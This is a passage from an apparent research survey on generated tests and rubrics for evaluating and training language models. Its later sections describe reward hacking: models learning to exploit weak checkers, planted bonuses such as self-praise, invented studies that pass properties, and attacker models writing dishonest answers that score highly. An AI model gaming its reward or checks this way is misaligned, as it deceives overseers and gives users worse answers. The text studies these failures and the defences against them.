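The first two programs form a group that scores 2 × 3 = 6, and the third scores 1 × 4 = 4, so CodeT picks a correct program even though the wrong one passes more tests. *ConVerTest*, the system in *Consistency Meets Verification* (2026), adapts CodeT's method to discard invalid tests. In this example, keeping only the tests that the winning group passes would remove the two wrong tests and no others.

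The method assumes that wrong programs are usually wrong in different ways. If the model had written `2 * n` twice and `n * n` once, the wrong group would score 2 × 4 = 8 and the correct group 1 × 3 = 3, so the same filter would discard the correct test `f(3) == 9`.

Chen and colleagues report a real case of this. A HumanEval task asks programs to sort a list in ascending order if the sum of its first and last values is odd, and in descending order if that sum is even. The description says "sum(first index value, last index value)", which some programs took to mean the sum of all the values from first to last. For [3, 1, 2], the first and last values add up to 5, so the correct result is [1, 2, 3]. All three values add up to 6, so the misreading gives [3, 2, 1]. Four programs with the misreading passed 138 tests, for a score of 4 × 138 = 552. Three correct programs passed 158 tests, but scored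 only 3 × 158 = 474.

CodeT still helped a lot on average. It raised the share of HumanEval problems solved by OpenAI's code-davinci-002, the strongest model tested, from 47.0% to 65.8%. Grouping the programs by their outputs alone and picking the largest group reached 55.1%, so more than half of the gain depended on the tests' expected outputs. The models tested are now obsolete, but CodeT is still used as a baseline, for example in *Inference-Time Code Selection via Symbolic Equivalence Partitioning* (2026). That comparison allowed up to 500 tests per problem on HumanEval+ but only 100 on LiveCodeBench, because generating tests for longer problems takes much more compute.

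With a weaker model, 53 of the 164 HumanEval problems had a correct program that wasn't in the winning group. Chen and colleagues attribute about a fifth of these failures to causes such as ambiguous descriptions, untested special cases and missing import statements, and the rest to the model not understanding the task. Agreement is therefore least reliable when the model doesn't understand the task, which is when a check is most needed. Mughal and Bilal also consider agreement among one model's programs weaker evidence than agreement with an independently written program.

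### Expert criteria for similar requests

Rubrics can draw on criteria that experts have already written for other requests. *RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) tested this on HealthBench, a medical benchmark with rubrics written by physicians. For each new question, the system finds 20 similar questions and shows their rubrics to Qwen3-14B, which writes the new rubric.

A model scored the responses twice, once with the generated rubrics and once with the physicians' rubrics for the same questions. The table shows the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

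| What the generator saw | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| The question only | 0.426 |
| Rubrics for random questions | 0.466 |
| Rubrics for similar questions | 0.495 |
| The same, with the generator's reasoning mode off | 0.545 |

The correlation rose by about 0.12 overall, but less than a quarter of this seems to come from choosing similar questions instead of random ones. Providing any physicians' rubrics at all helped slightly more, and turning off the reasoning mode helped most, although Dhole didn't report the first two rows with reasoning off.

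Retrieval also cut the share of physicians' criteria that the generated rubrics missed from 56% to 41%, and the share of generated criteria that matched none of the physicians' from 56% to 42%. But it made the rubrics more repetitive. For the case of a woman in labour at a rural health post, one rubric generated with retrieved examples gives points for urging a transfer to a better-equipped hospital and takes points away for failing to urge one, so it counts the same advice twice.

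The rubric that the generator wrote without examples for this question contains a more basic error. A response gets an item's points if it satisfies the item, so items with negative points should describe mistakes. But the rubric assigns −3 points to "Does not recommend waiting beyond 1-2 hours for complications to resolve", which penalizes a response for correctly avoiding that advice. Five of the ten items have this error. A response that satisfies all ten would score 17 − 17 = 0, while one that satisfies the five positive items and makes all five mistakes would score the full 17.

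This error is probably common in the rubrics written without examples, because those rubrics gave the physician-written responses an average score slightly below zero, while the physicians' own rubrics gave them 0.37. With random examples the average was 0.40, so expert rubrics may help partly by showing the generator how the points work. Scoring one known good response would have exposed the error without any retrieval.

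The method also needs a collection of expert rubrics for similar requests, and few subjects have one. Even where one exists, a criterion from a similar question may not fit the new one. For example, advice that suits a woman in labour at a city hospital could be useless at a rural health post.

### Asking the user

When a request is ambiguous, the user may be the only one who can say which reading is right, but she can't review hundreds of tests. In *Interactive Code Generation via Test-Driven User-Intent Formalization*, Lahiri, Fakhoury and colleagues (2022) built TiCoder, which asks her about only a few.

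TiCoder has a model write several programs and tests, then prioritizes tests on which the programs disagree. Lahiri gives the example request "Find the shared elements from two lists." Suppose six programs list each shared element once and four keep repeats. For [1, 2] and [2, 3], they all return [2], so asking the user about these lists would not help choose between the programs. For [1, 1, 2] and [1, 1, 3], six return [1] and four return [1, 1]. TiCoder can ask whether [1, 1] is right, and the user can answer yes, no or undefined. If the answer is no, TiCoder discards the four programs that keep repeats.

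The first experiments used OpenAI's Codex and simulated the user's answers. With one to five questions, the share of problems solved rose by 22 to 38 percentage points on MBPP and by 25 to 54 on HumanEval. A later paper, *LLM-Based Test-Driven Interactive Code Generation* (2024), found an average gain of 46 points within five questions, across four newer models and two sets of Python problems.

Those gains are closer to an upper limit than to what users should expect, because the simulated answers were idealized. A real user may misread a test, and one wrong answer can discard every correct program. The later paper also reports a study in which 15 programmers used TiCoder. According to Lahiri, they were about twice as likely to judge generated code correctly with TiCoder as without it, and they reported less mental effort. These results are encouraging, but they measure how well people judge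 programs, not how many more problems they solve.

TiCoder's questions can't reveal a mistake that all the programs share. If every program for the sorting task added up all the values, they would all return [3, 2, 1] for [3, 1, 2], and no difference in their outputs would mark that list as one to ask the user about.

The question may also be the first time the user thinks about repeated elements. Her answer then settles what counts as correct, and she could not have listed it as a criterion beforehand. This is a reason to show people some outputs before they finalize their criteria. But the outputs can influence them too much, which is why RubricBench's annotators wrote their rubrics from the requests alone. Asking about a disagreement without revealing which answer most programs gave might reduce that influence.

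An approved property can cover every input and an approved test covers only one, but people can judge a test more easily because it is concrete. The expert reviewers who missed the empty-list error in the earlier specification for common elements might well have noticed it in a test that expects an empty list for [1, 2] and [2, 3].

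## When models are trained to satisfy generated properties

A set of properties that works well for testing a model's existing outputs can fail as a training reward, because reinforcement learning changes the model to produce more of the outputs that score well. If one kind of wrong answer satisfies the properties, training makes that kind more common.

Suppose a model answers questions about medicines, and the properties accept every right answer and 2% of the wrong ones. The wrong answers that pass all back a false claim with an invented study. Training then makes the model write more like its accepted answers. The table shows how many accepted answers are wrong at each level of question difficulty.

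| Right answers | Wrong answers that pass | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 0.6% | 0.8% |
| 10% | 1.8% | 15% |
| 1% | 2.0% | 66% |

On the hardest questions, two thirds of the answers that training reinforces contain an invented study. Inventing studies is also easier to learn, because the same habit works for every question, while the model has to learn each right answer separately. If the model learns to invent a study whenever it doesn't know the answer, nearly all of its wrong answers will satisfy the properties, instead of 2%.

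Researchers call it reward hacking when a model learns to satisfy the properties without giving a correct answer. A sufficient set of properties would prevent this, but rubrics for open-ended requests are rarely sufficient. Invalid properties also do more damage in training than in testing, because the model learns to stop giving correct answers that violate them.

With rubrics, reward hacking can happen in two ways. The checker may credit an item that the response doesn't satisfy, or the response may satisfy the items and still be bad.

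### When the checker is wrong

In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) studied the two separately. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions, each with its own rubric. For each subject, they trained once with a weak checker, GPT-4o-mini, and once with a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 then applied the same rubrics to the same responses, so any difference between the panel's scores and the training scores comes from the checkers.

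On responses from the untrained model, GPT-4o-mini agreed with the panel on 83% of medical items and 76% of scientific ones, and GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92% of each. Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the items that the training checker had newly credited. The table shows the share of these items, by weight, that all three panel members rejected.

| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
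| Medicine | rose from 39% to 65% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Science | rose from 63% to 75% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

If the panel is right, about two thirds of the apparent new improvements late in the medical run with the weak checker were therefore the checker's mistakes. The model's scores on HealthBench, the medical benchmark with physicians' rubrics, are consistent with this. With the weak checker, the scores peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of their gain by step 450, while with the strong checker they were still improving at the end of the run.

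The checkers' mistakes fell into three groups of similar size. A checker gave credit for an item with several parts when the response covered only some of them, treated something as stated when it wasn't, or accepted a related idea in place of the required one. GPT-4o-mini made about seven times as many of these mistakes as GPT-OSS-120B, but the proportions were nearly the same for both models and hardly changed during training. Limiting each item to a single requirement would prevent the first kind of mistake.

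A developer who can't afford a panel may still be able to tell when to stop training. Mahmoud and colleagues had the model write responses with the rubric in its prompt, then measured how much less probable those responses were under the model when the rubric was removed. This gap shrinks as the model learns to write responses that satisfy the rubrics. In all four runs, the gap was smallest within 100 steps of the panel score's peak. The training checker's score didn't show when to stop, because it kept rising until the end of training or very close to it.

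Ordinary checkers have many biases, so it is hard to tell which one a model is exploiting. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore planted a known bias. One judge scored each response against its rubric, and another added a bonus if the response had a certain irrelevant feature: particular words, a blessing, self-praise or a fixed format. They trained Qwen3-4B with each feature on two datasets. The model learned to exploit the bonus in six of the eight runs.

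The exploitation began between steps 68 and 478. It tended to begin earlier when the feature was more common in good responses than in bad ones at the start of training. Wang and colleagues suspect that in the two runs without exploitation, the feature was too rare for the model to discover the bonus in time. A test on ordinary responses would provide little evidence about such a bias, because few of them would trigger it.

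Exploiting the biases made the models worse at their tasks. Training on the HealthBench rubrics alone raised the model's score on that benchmark from 42.8 to 47.4, but adding the bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1. Some of the models that exploited a bonus scored no lower on Arena-Hard, where a judge model compares whole responses, perhaps because the judge favors some of the same features. Because the biases were planted, the study can show how a model comes to exploit a bias but not how common such biases are in ordinary checkers.

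Wang and colleagues also built an agent that reads the training logs, without seeing the bonus, and estimates when the exploitation began. Its best version was off by 20 steps on average. Simpler monitors that judged each step in isolation missed three of the six cases, probably because a self-praising response looks harmless unless it is seen alongside others that have all started doing the same.

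### When the rubric is wrong

A better checker doesn't help if the rubric leaves something out. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel compare the untrained model with the one trained on medical questions under the strong checker. With the rubrics, the judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of the questions. Without them, the same judges preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. They also rated both models' responses from 1 to 7 without the rubrics:

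| Quality | Change after training |
|---|---|
| Completeness | +1.07 |
| Factual correctness | −0.85 |
| Relevance | −1.10 |
| Conciseness | −2.91 |
| Overall | −1.02 |

The likely reason is that about 90% of the rubrics' weight went to items that reward a response for containing something, and only 9% to items that require a claim to be true or something to be absent. During training, the share of items satisfied rose from 28% to 43% for the first kind and fell from 52% to 50% for the second. The responses became much longer and made more claims, including more false ones.

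Every item in such a rubric may be valid, but the set isn't sufficient, because it is much easier to list what a good answer contains than all the ways an answer can go wrong. For the same reason, the wrong answer in the earlier example about feeding raisins to a dog scored higher because it earned points for a friendly tone and other extras.

The judges without rubrics could be the ones who were wrong, since such judges often did little better than guessing on RubricBench. In many RubricBench pairs, the worse response was longer or more polished. A bias toward length can't explain the result in this study, because the judges preferred the shorter responses, but the three models on the panel could share other biases. The researchers also trained each version only once. The effect was weaker in science, where the judges without rubrics preferred the trained model on 37.6% of the questions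 and overall quality fell by only 0.31 points.

The physicians' rubrics in HealthBench are independent of the training rubrics but have a similar imbalance, with 76% of the weight on content that should be present. If both sets of rubrics leave out the same things, that may explain why the run with the strong checker was still improving on HealthBench at the end, although the judges without rubrics preferred the untrained model.

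### ImpossibleRubrics

The training studies used rubrics from existing collections. In *ImpossibleRubrics*, Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) tested how easily a model can exploit rubrics that current generators write from the request alone. They had a strong model read each rubric and write the answer it predicted would score highest, without any training. Training might eventually find similar answers.

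The benchmark has 169 tasks, each with a few documents and a question that calls for a confident conclusion the documents can't support. There may be too little evidence, for example, or credible sources may contradict each other. An honest answer has to explain the problem. Each task also has a "certificate" that lists what an honest answer must say and must not claim, and the generator has no access to it.

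Each test has four steps:

1. A generator reads the question and the documents and writes a rubric worth 100 points. The prompt doesn't mention that the question might be unanswerable.
2. An attacker, Claude Opus 5, reads the rubric and writes an answer $a^*$ that aims for the highest score, whether or not it is honest.
3. Claude Haiku 4.5 uses the rubric to score this answer and a prepared honest answer $a_0$.
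4. A verifier, also Claude Opus 5, decides whether the attacker's answer violates the certificate.

With $J$ for the score, the rubric counts as exploited if

$$J(a^*) \ge J(a_0) \quad \text{and} \quad a^* \text{ violates the certificate}$$

A very strict rubric isn't exploited as long as the honest answer still scores higher.

In one task, the user demands a single percentage, without hedging, for the probability that ivermectin prevents certain COVID-19 outcomes. The documents report no trials on preventing infection and only very uncertain evidence about hospital patients. Claude Sonnet wrote a rubric that gives 20 points for answering "0.0%" about prevention, on the grounds that no trials exist, and 15 for not hedging. The attacker answered 0.0% and scored 100, while the honest answer, that the documents give no basis for a probability, scored 36.

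A lack of trials doesn't show that a drug never works, so the item is invalid. As with the infeasible request in RubricBench, the item is based on the assumption that a correct answer does what the user literally asks.

Qin and colleagues compared eleven generators on 150 of the tasks and on a hard set of 45. The table shows the share of tasks on which the attacker exploited the rubric, for six of the generators and two fixed rubrics.

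| Author of the rubric | 150 tasks | 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 10% | 42% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| DeepSeek V4-Flash | 17% | 69% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| Same rubric for every task: "be decisive, penalize hedging" | | 64% |
| Rubric written from the certificate | | 0% |

Across all eleven generators, the rates ranged from 8% to 26% in the first column and from 36% to 98% in the second, which covers the hard tasks. These were the tasks on which the attacker had exploited at least two of three reference generators, so the second column is weak evidence of how often generators fail in general. Chance also inflated some of those figures. When Haiku 4.5 wrote three new rubrics for each hard task, its rate fell from 98% to 82%. Claude Opus 4.8 wrote six rubrics per task, and on 27 of the 45 tasks only some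 of them were exploitable. Whether a rubric is safe to train on can therefore depend on which draft the generator produces.

Most of the failures came from tasks with insufficient evidence or conflicting sources. Qin and colleagues broke down the results by task type for three Claude generators, and the attacker succeeded on 52% to 60% of the insufficient-evidence tasks, 16% to 24% of the conflicting-source tasks, and none of the false-premise tasks. The generators seem much better at detecting questions that contradict the documents than questions that the documents don't settle.

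The 0% in the last row shows that a rubric can reward honesty on these tasks, but it isn't independent evidence, because the verifier used the same certificates to judge the answers. The 64% is more surprising, because seven of the eleven generators did no better than a rubric that rewards only confidence. An attacker may learn from a specific item exactly which false claim to make, as happened with the ivermectin rubric.

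The researchers got somewhat better results by adding an instruction that the rubric should reward faithful handling of the evidence and penalize claims that go beyond it. On the hard tasks, the rate fell from 36% to 22% for Claude Opus 5, from 42% to 36% for GPT-5.6 Sol and from 67% to 49% for Claude Sonnet 5. Only the drop for Claude Sonnet 5 was statistically significant, and it was no longer significant after correcting for three comparisons. The researchers didn't test whether the new rubrics also reward refusing questions that have an answer.

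### How much depends on the verifier

The verifier strongly affects all these rates. In 2,100 tests, it found that the attacker's answer violated the certificate 522 times, and 514 of those counted as exploits, so the comparison of scores almost never changed the result after the verifier found a violation.

Qin and colleagues tested how much the choice of verifier matters by changing only the verifier for 45 rubrics written by Claude Opus 5, with attacks by GPT-5.5. Claude Opus 5 found exploits on 33.3% of the tasks, Gemini 3.8 Flash on 66.7% and GPT-5.6 Sol on 75.6%. Gemini and GPT-5.6 Sol both flagged all 15 of the answers that Opus flagged.

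It isn't clear which verifier is right. One of the researchers agreed with Opus on 38 of 40 other answers, which suggests that the stricter verifiers flag too much. But an audit found that some certificates leave out requirements and some of the "honest" answers have faults, so the standard itself is uncertain. The 8% to 26% range could be much too low, and the ranking of generators might change with another verifier. Still, it seems safe to conclude that the attacker can exploit a good number of generated rubrics, since even the most lenient of the three verifiers found many cases.

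A smaller experiment tried the rubrics on ordinary answers. For 18 of the hard tasks, Claude Sonnet wrote five answers without seeing the rubric, and the judge picked the one with the highest score. The chosen answer was honest on all 13 tasks that had at least one honest answer, and the other five tasks had none. Of the chosen answers, 28% violated the certificate, compared with 44% of answers picked at random. The rubrics were therefore useful for choosing among answers that weren't written to exploit them, even though an attacker can often exploit the generator that produced them. The sample is small, but the result shows the same difference between testing and training as the 2% example.

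### Who judges a remedy

Proposed remedies revise the rubric before training, hide parts of it during training, or update it as the model changes. A remedy can appear to work because the judge scoring the results misses the same flaws as the training reward, so it matters how each remedy was evaluated.

*Rubric Armor* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) revises the rubric before training. *Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves out random rubric items at each training step. *EvoRubrics* (Ding, Huang and colleagues, 2026) trains the rubric generator together with the model.

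| Remedy | Checker in training | Judge of the trained model | Basis for the judgment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RubricArmor | GPT-4.1-mini | GPT-4.1 | Three general benchmarks |
| Rubric dropout | GPT-4o-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Other rubrics, for medical and research questions |
| EvoRubrics | DeepSeek-V3.2 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | Other medical rubrics and two general benchmarks |

All three studies tested the model on requests it hadn't trained on. Their main results all rely on models as judges, and only the dropout study used a judge from a different company than the training checker.

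### Attacking the rubric before training

RubricArmor tries to find exploits in a rubric before the trained model does. An attacker writes a response that satisfies every item in the rubric but has a serious defect. If the checker gives the response full marks and a quality judge confirms the defect, another model revises the rubric. The system keeps the revision only if the defective response now fails and a reviewer approves it. The process stops after seven rounds, or earlier if three rounds in a row produce no accepted revision.

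In one example, the user asks for the capital of France, and the response says that the capital is Paris and that Paris is in Asia. The first rubric checks only the name of the capital, so the response passes. The revised rubric also checks the location. But a response that puts Paris on the Thames might still pass, and no number of rounds of revision can cover every false statement.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues tested the rubrics on pairs of responses in which one is known to be better. The better response scored higher in 77.1% of cases on average with RubricArmor, 74.0% with the best competing method and 70.1% with rubrics written in one step. Accuracy was lower when the attacker only described possible defects instead of writing actual responses (71.7%), and when it wrote responses without deliberate defects (72.8%). The rubrics hardly grew longer, so the improvement came from better items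 rather than more of them.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues then trained three small models on rubrics for 2,000 requests. The models trained with RubricArmor did best in 13 of 15 comparisons. For Qwen2.5-3B, the length-adjusted win rate on AlpacaEval rose from 15.6% to 24.3%, compared with 22.8% for the best competitor. RubricArmor led in every comparison that adjusted for length or style. This matters because trained models often exploit rubrics by writing more, but the researchers call this result only "indirect evidence" of less reward hacking. The study by Mahmoud and colleagues suggests a more direct test, which is to check whether the training score and an independent score diverge during training.

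In the main experiments, one model, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, served as attacker, quality judge, repairer and reviewer. RubricArmor can therefore fix omissions that this model can recognize, but probably not mistakes that all four roles share.

### Leaving out random items

A simpler method, rubric dropout, ignores a random 30% to 50% of the items in each rubric at each training step. It scores all responses to a request on the same remaining items, because training compares those responses with one another.

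Dropout may work because a trick that satisfies one item no longer raises the reward every time. Suppose half the items are left out at random, and two responses are each 4 points ahead of the others when all items are counted. One gets its lead from a single item worth 4 points, and the other from four items worth 1 point each. With dropout, both lead by 2 points on average, but the first lead is either 4 or 0, while the second is usually between 1 and 3. Training should make slower progress towards the first kind of response because its reward is noisier. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and don't claim to have shown that this is why dropout works.

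They trained Qwen3 models of three sizes. Every 20 steps, the training checker and Claude Sonnet 4.6 both scored each model on benchmarks outside the training data. Without dropout, the two scores rose together at first and then diverged. For the largest model on medical questions, Sonnet's score peaked at 31.2% around step 240 and then declined, while the training checker's score kept rising, to 72%. If Sonnet were only a stricter judge, its scores would have been lower throughout, but they wouldn't have fallen while the checker's rose.

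The table shows Sonnet's scores for the largest model, with 8 billion parameters.

| | Medicine: peak | Medicine: late average | Science: peak | Science: late average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No dropout | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| 30% of items left out | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| 50% of items left out | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout made the decline smaller but didn't stop it. In science, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the items left out. Stopping training at the peak without dropout would have helped more than dropout did, provided someone could tell when the score had peaked. Dropout helped the smaller models less consistently, and leaving out 60% of the items was slightly worse than leaving out none. Each result comes from a single training run.

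Rubrics often repeat a requirement in different words, which weakens dropout. If three items require a clear structure and each has a 50% chance of being dropped, all three are dropped together only 12.5% of the time. A variant therefore groups similar items and keeps or drops each group as a whole. With Sonnet, it scored higher than ordinary dropout for every model size and in both subjects.

This is the best of the three evaluations because both the judge and the rubrics differed from those used in training. But the judge still worked from rubrics. If these rubrics, like HealthBench's, give most of their weight to content that should be present, the scores could fail to reflect some of the harm that judges without rubrics noticed in the study by Mahmoud and colleagues.

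### Rubrics that change during training

A fixed rubric also becomes less informative as the model improves. Once every answer satisfies every item, the scores are all equal and the model can't learn from them. EvoRubrics addresses this by training a rubric generator alongside the model. At each step, the model writes several answers to a request and the generator writes several rubrics for it. A judge scores every answer with every rubric, and each answer's reward is its average score.

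The generator gets a higher reward if its rubric spreads out the answers' scores, if the rubric's items differ from one another, if the rubric resembles an existing one for the same request, and if revising the answers to suit the new rubric raises their scores on the existing one. In the experiments, the existing rubrics came from HealthBench, so physicians had already written one for every training request, but a user with a new kind of request would have none.

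Ding and colleagues report that EvoRubrics consistently did better than fixed rubrics and earlier methods with changing rubrics. But DeepSeek-V3.2 was the judge in both training and evaluation, so a model that had learned to exploit the judge's mistakes could score higher in both, and the comparison can't distinguish this from real improvement.

They also report gains from a version that needs no existing rubrics. This version replaces the two parts that depend on them with one that rewards a rubric if revising the answers to suit it raises their scores on that rubric. Suppose half of the answers recommend seeing a specialist, and the generator writes the item "recommends a specialist". This item spreads the scores as widely as possible, and the model can easily revise the other answers to satisfy it. An item about the correct dose could earn the same reward, so the reward doesn't favour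 the more important item.

*Co-Evolving LLM Evaluators and Policies via DynamicRubric* (2026) belongs to the same family of methods, which Qin and colleagues describe as adapting the rubrics or the evaluator while the model learns. Any such method needs a fixed standard outside the training loop, because if the rubric and the model change together, a rising score doesn't show whether the answers got better or the rubric got easier.
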